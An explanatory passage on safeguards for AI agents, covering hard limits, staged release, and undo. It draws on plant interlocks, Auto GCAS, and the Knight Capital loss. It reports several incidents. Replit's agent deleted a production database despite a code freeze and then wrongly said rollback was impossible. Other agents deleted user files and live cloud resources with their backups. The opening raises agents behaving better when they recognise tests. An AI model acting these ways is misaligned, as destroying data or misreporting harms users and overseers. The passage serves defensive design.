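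If an agent misbehaves more often after release, one possible reason is that it recognized the earlier tests as tests. Another is that real users may bring harder tasks. To distinguish between these, developers can rebuild a sample of the real cases as tests. If the agent misbehaves less often on the rebuilt cases than on the originals, either the copies are inaccurate or the agent is treating them differently.

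This comparison needs a lot of real use. By the $3/n$ rule, showing that a fault occurs in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations takes about 300,000 fault-free conversations, and a person or a program has to check them all. A popular chatbot has that many in a few minutes, but an agent that negotiates 40 contracts a month would take 625 years to reach that number.

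## Hard limits, staged release and undo

An agent can pass every test and still do damage after release, either because the tests missed something or because it behaved better in testing than in real use. So its operators also need safeguards that don't depend on predicting what it will do. They can set limits it cannot cross, start it on a few cases, and keep a way to undo its actions.

### Why a plant measures the same pressure twice

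A chemical plant's interlocks usually belong to a safety system separate from the ordinary control system, with its own sensors and small computer. When a reading crosses a limit, the safety system closes valves or cuts power to bring the plant to a safe state.

The duplication looks wasteful until a sensor fails. Suppose a pressure sensor sticks at a normal reading once in 50 years. The controller, or an agent giving it targets, goes on heating the vessel because the pressure looks fine. If the interlock reads the same sensor, it won't react either, so the vessel exceeds its limit once in 50 years. If the interlock has its own sensor and fails on one in 100 of the occasions when the plant needs it, the yearly rate is

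$$\frac{1}{50} \times \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{5{,}000}.$$

Multiplying the two failure probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent. They may not be, for instance if the same deposit clogs both sensors or the same technician miscalibrates both.

IEC 61511 is the International Electrotechnical Commission's standard for these systems in the process industry. Its 2003 edition requires designers to assess such common causes and to keep the ordinary control system separate enough that it can't compromise the safety system (IEC, 2003). If one device's failure would both upset the process and weaken the protection against that upset, the two systems may share the device only after an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable.

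Under the same edition, designers may assume only a less than tenfold reduction in risk from an ordinary control system, unless they build it to the safety standard. IEC's *Functional safety* (2017) has since replaced that text, but the engineering consultancy Kenexis describes the same ceiling of ten in the newer clauses. HSE's *Control systems*, guidance from the UK's workplace safety regulator, gives a typical assumption that an operator fails to take the right action one time in ten. Exceptional care over alarms and training may improve this to one in 100. Asking somebody to watch an agent and step in is therefore a fairly weak protection by itself.

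The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) gives another reason for separation: engineers change the control system far more often than the safety system. If the two are separate, a change to one doesn't require a new safety assessment of the other. This would be useful with a language model, which its provider may replace several times a year. The Association also describes newer plants that connect both systems to one network, or let engineers program both from a single workstation. Passwords normally protect the safety program, but an agent with access to that workstation would be much closer to the limits meant to stop it.

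In the chemical-plant experiment, the rule checks examined each command before it reached the plant. An interlock responds to the pressure rather than the command, so it can still work if the agent and the checks make the same mistake. But it needs a quantity it can measure and a safe state to put the plant in, and a shutdown interrupts production.

### Taking over from the pilot

An aircraft can't shut down in mid-air, so its last safeguard has to take control and fly it. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter predicts the aircraft's path from its position and compares it with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, the system warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls into a 5 g climb and hands back control.

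Shapiro, in *Point of Recovery*, describes how the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) saved a student pilot who had lost consciousness in a turn of more than 8 g. The jet fell from over three miles to under 4,400 feet before the system pulled it out. Shapiro also lists the system's three requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Preventing collisions comes last because pilots would soon switch off a system that seized the controls during ordinary low flying. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, report that pilots of light aircraft often ignore or disable systems that give too many false warnings.

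The system avoids false alarms mainly by waiting. At speed $v$, pulling out of a dive at angle $\theta$ with a load of $n$ times normal weight uses up a height of roughly

$$\Delta h \approx \frac{v^2(1-\cos\theta)}{g\,(n-1)}.$$

Pulling out of a 30-degree dive at 200 metres per second takes about 140 metres of height at 5 g and about 550 metres at 2 g. A gentler override therefore has to act earlier, when the pilot may still be about to pull up. Autopilots in light aircraft generally stay below 2 g, which looked like a serious obstacle to using the system in them, but early flight tests suggest that less force is enough if the system can choose among several escape routes.

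LeClair and colleagues also want to limit the override. In their design, the override sends requests to the autopilot, which carries them out only at its normal rates. A single fault can then cause a wrong turn but not a violent one, and the pilot can disconnect the system.

During testing, Auto GCAS made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure. By the $3/n$ rule, that puts the failure rate below about 0.2% in conditions like those tested. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 11 aircraft and 12 pilots in service, while Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* gives 12 aircraft and 13 pilots. Neither page has a date, so the higher count may be the later one.

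The override works so well partly because climbing is nearly always safe. Many agents have no action that is as safe to fall back on. For example, an agent that stops halfway through moving a company's customer records may leave some of them in neither the old system nor the new one.

### Four million trades in 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US trading firm, lost more than $460 million on 1 August 2012 because its software kept sending orders that it should have stopped. The US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) explains how this happened.

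Knight's order router split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges. The firm was updating it for a New York Stock Exchange programme that began that day. The new code reused a flag, a yes-or-no setting, that had once switched on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. The gradual installation gave little protection because the programme hadn't started, so no customer was sending the orders that would have revealed the mistake.

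On 1 August, seven servers handled those orders correctly. On the eighth server, the flag switched on Power Peg. Power Peg had originally counted the shares it traded and stopped when it had filled the customer's order. In 2005, Knight had moved the counter to another part of the program without retesting Power Peg, so it no longer stopped. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion of shares that it would have to buy back.

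Several simple checks were missing. The router didn't compare outgoing orders with incoming ones, and it had no procedure for halting when its behaviour became abnormal. The account where the unwanted shares accumulated had a $2 million limit, but no program enforced it. At the average pace that morning, the positions grew by about $2.5 million a second, so an enforced limit would have taken effect almost at once.

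Knight relied on people instead. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a monitoring screen, but the screen didn't show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy. An internal system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened. Nobody acted on them, because Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts and staff didn't generally read them.

Staff then tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which made things worse because incoming orders switched on Power Peg there too. Going back to an earlier version is safe only if everything it depends on, in this case the meaning of the flag, goes back as well.

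### Limits on each order and on the total

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this, Rule 15c3-5, in 2010, and brokers had to comply with its main requirements from July 2011. Brokers need automatic controls that block an order before it reaches the market if it would take a customer or the firm past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also catch apparent duplicates and orders with an unreasonable price or size. Brokers have to review the controls at least once a year, and their chief executive has to certify them.

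Knight had reviewed its controls and concluded that it complied with the rule. But the first review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked, and did not cover what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule.

The European Union's rules on algorithmic trading (RTS 6), which have applied since January 2018, put more weight on precautions before release. Firms have to test algorithms in an environment separate from live trading. Before deployment, they also have to set limits on the number of financial instruments an algorithm trades, the price, value and number of its orders, its positions and the number of trading venues it uses. They need a way to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The system also has to switch itself off after a set number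 of repeated executions and stay off until a designated person turns it back on, a control that seems well suited to Knight's problem.

A company could put similar limits on an agent that pays invoices. A cap of $1,000 per payment isn't enough, since the agent could pay the same invoice 500 times. The company also needs a daily total, a limit for each recipient and a check for duplicates. Tech Policy Press describes this as a general problem, in which users approve individual operations but the harm appears in their combined outcome. The program that enforces the totals should hold the bank credentials, so the agent can't pay anyone without going through it.

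Tight limits will sometimes stop legitimate work, such as an unusually large tax payment. A person, not the agent, should then be able to raise the limit for that payment.

### What a first batch can reveal

A staged release starts the agent on a small batch of real cases, often after a period in shadow mode. Suppose 1% of an agent's actions do harm, though its developers don't know it. In a first batch of 100 actions, the chance of at least one harm is

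$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%,$$

and the expected number of harms is one. If the company had released the agent to all 100,000 cases at once, it would have expected 1,000.

The first batch has a 37% chance of causing no harm, in which case the second stage begins. If that stage has 1,000 actions, it will almost certainly expose the problem, with ten expected harms. The plan's expected total is therefore about $1 + 0.37 \times 10 = 4.7$ harms, assuming that the operators notice every harm by the end of the batch and stop.

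More generally, if a share $p$ of actions does harm and the batch has $n$ actions, the chance of finding out is about

$$1 - e^{-pn}.$$

The product $pn$ is also the expected number of harms in the batch. A batch large enough to give a 63% chance of discovering the fault therefore causes one harm on average, and one large enough to give a 95% chance causes three, however common or rare the fault is. Stopping the batch at the first harm lowers the expected number, but the operators still discover the fault only after that harm has happened. Staged release is therefore a poor method when even a single harm, such as a death or the publication of patients' records, is unacceptable.

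Rare faults are a problem even when each one is tolerable. If an agent is due to take 100,000 actions and one in 10,000 does harm, a first batch of 100 has only a 1% chance of showing the fault. The remaining 99,900 actions will then cause harm about ten times.

Slow detection of harm can remove most of the benefit of a staged release. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, 1% of them harmful, and customers take ten days to notice and complain. The first harm will probably occur within hours, but by the time the company hears of it, the agent will have taken about 10,000 more actions, about 100 of them harmful. The company would do better to run the first 100 cases and then wait ten days, though a product team may find it hard to wait that long. Kaffes, a researcher at Columbia University, notes in *Imagine Everything That Could Go Wrong* that people may take hours or days to notice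 an agent's mistake.

The calculation also assumes that operators can recognise a harm as the agent's fault. Suppose 2% of refunds lead to a complaint when people handle them, and 3% when the agent does. A single complaint doesn't show that the agent was at fault, so the company has to compare the two complaint rates. It needs about 3,800 refunds in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. By then the agent will have caused about 38 extra complaints.

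Even a large first batch can give misleading results if the team fills it with friendly customers and simple requests. Some harms appear only at full scale. An agent may reorder stock well for ten shops but empty the supplier's warehouse when it orders for a thousand.

### Snapshots and branches

If the operators can undo an action, they can tolerate more mistakes at each stage. Software offers the best tools for undoing actions. A snapshot records the state of a system at one moment, and restoring it brings that state back. A branch is a copy of a database that the agent can change while customers keep using the original.

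The database company Neon uses copy-on-write because copying a large database in full every time would take too long. A new copy, called a branch, starts with no data of its own and refers to the same stored pages as the original. When the agent changes data on a page, the system writes a new version of that page for the branch and leaves the old one alone. Creating a branch is therefore fast even if the database is huge. The coding service Replit uses these branches to save an app's code and data together, because old code may not work with a newer database.

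In a guide to building such checkpoints, Neon suggests saving a database snapshot every time an agent modifies an app. This works well while the agent is building the app alone. Once customers are using the app, restoring a snapshot also removes whatever they have done since it was saved. Suppose a shop takes 200 orders an hour and saves a snapshot every hour. If somebody notices an agent's mistake after three hours, the last good snapshot is on average three and a half hours old, and restoring it would erase about 700 orders. Staff can try to recover those orders from other records, or repair only the damaged entries, but both take longer than restoring a snapshot.

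A snapshot also covers only the company's own system. If the agent paid a supplier after the snapshot, the restored database will show the invoice as unpaid, and the agent may pay it again. A log of outside actions, stored where the restoration can't overwrite it, prevents this.

Keeping the agent away from live data is safer still. Developers usually have a test system for trying out changes and a production system for customers, and an agent that can log in only to the first can't delete anything in the second. Test data also has to be kept out of the production system. In October 2011, Knight ran a disaster drill with test data over a weekend, and one trading desk was still using that data on Monday morning. The firm lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that system but, according to the SEC, didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders, and the much larger loss followed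 ten months later.

### Three agents that deleted data

In July 2025, the technology investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent. He had declared a code freeze, meaning that the agent should change nothing, but it deleted his production database. It then told him a rollback was impossible, but he tried one and it worked. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

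Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and announced changes. The company began separating development and production databases automatically, improved its rollback system and developed a planning-only mode, in which users can discuss changes with the agent without risk to the live app. The separation is the most important change because, unlike the instruction to freeze the code, it doesn't depend on the agent obeying. In December, Brewster and Chávez described a fuller version of the system in *Inside Replit’s Snapshot Engine*, with isolated sandboxes, versioned databases and near-instant copies of the file system.

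A few days after Lemkin's loss, Google's Gemini CLI agent deleted files belonging to Anurag Gupta, a user who was trying it out. A command to create a folder had apparently failed, but the agent carried on as if the folder existed, so each file it "moved" there overwrote the one before. In *Remediation*, Vanlightly doubts that an agent in this position should attempt a repair, since it has lost track of the system's actual state and may do more damage. Both cases support giving the undo function to a person or a separate program, because the agent's judgment of whether recovery is possible is unreliable.

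An undo function is also useless if the agent can delete the backups. In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the education site DataTalks.Club, asked Anthropic's Claude Code to remove some duplicate resources from his Amazon cloud account. The agent was using Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud resources according to a file that lists them, and the file it had loaded included the live site. One command removed the servers, the database and its automatic snapshots. Grigorev could no longer see any backup, but Amazon's support staff found one and restored it about a day later. Afterwards he turned on deletion protection, kept backups outside Terraform's control and went back to running destructive commands himself.

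Lemkin and Grigorev both got their data back, but neither knew beforehand that he would. A company can find out in advance by practising recovery. If it restores a backup to a spare machine every night for a year without a failure, the $3/n$ rule puts the failure rate below about 0.8%. These drills should include the case where the agent's own credentials have been used to delete everything they give access to.

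### Actions that can only be compensated

Restoring a snapshot can't undo some actions, such as sending an email. Software engineers handle these with a compensating action, a second action that makes up for the first. In a task with several steps, the program stores a compensation for each step. If the fourth step fails, it runs the compensations for the third, second and first, in that order. If a later step in booking a business trip fails, for example, the program might cancel the hotel and then the flight.

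According to the software blog tianpan.co (2026), compensations are imperfect. A company can send a correction, but the customer has already read the original message. An airline may keep a cancellation fee. The best time to look for effects that can't be undone is before the agent gets the tool, because some actions will turn out to have no remedy.

| Action | Type | Remedy | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
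| Editing a file | Reversible | Restore the earlier version | Decisions based on the wrong version |
| Deleting records | Reversible with a protected backup | Restore the backup | Loss of changes made since the backup |
| Moving money between the company's own accounts | Reversible | Transfer it back | Fees, or a bill that went unpaid in between |
| Paying an outsider | Compensable if the recipient cooperates | Request a refund | The whole loss, if the recipient is a fraudster |
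| Buying shares | Compensable | Sell them | Trading costs and any fall in price |
| Sending a message | Compensable at best | Send a correction | Whatever the reader did in the meantime |
| Disclosing a password | Compensable | Change the password | Anything an intruder did before the change |
| Disclosing personal data | Neither | None | Copies that nobody can recall |

*The Compensating Transaction Your Agent Never Runs* (tianpan.co, 2026) recommends attaching these categories to the tool rather than the task, so that every agent that uses the tool gets the same protection. Minor, reversible actions can then run automatically, while irreversible ones always need approval. This is a good default for a narrow tool such as "send email". It works less well for a command line, a single tool that can list a folder, wipe a disk or upload a customer database. Developers have to classify those commands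 one by one, or confine them to a copy of the system where mistakes don't matter.

Some irreversible actions become reversible if the software delays them. In *What If AI Agents Had an Undo Button on Every API?*, miclchen suggests saving emails as drafts and moving deleted files to the trash, so that a reviewer can look at a whole batch before anything takes effect. The delay helps only if the reviewer reads the batch. HSE's one-in-ten figure is for operators responding to alarms, and someone approving the 200th harmless draft of the day might do worse. It makes sense to send only the risky drafts for review and release the rest after a short wait, during which anyone can cancel them.

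Staged release and undo don't help once personal data have left the company. Someone who has read a patient's diagnosis will still know it after a correction, and even a first batch of 100 messages could contain such a disclosure. The practical protection is to withhold the data from the agent from the start. An agent that schedules hospital appointments needs to know when a patient is free and how long the visit will take, but it can usually do without the medical notes.
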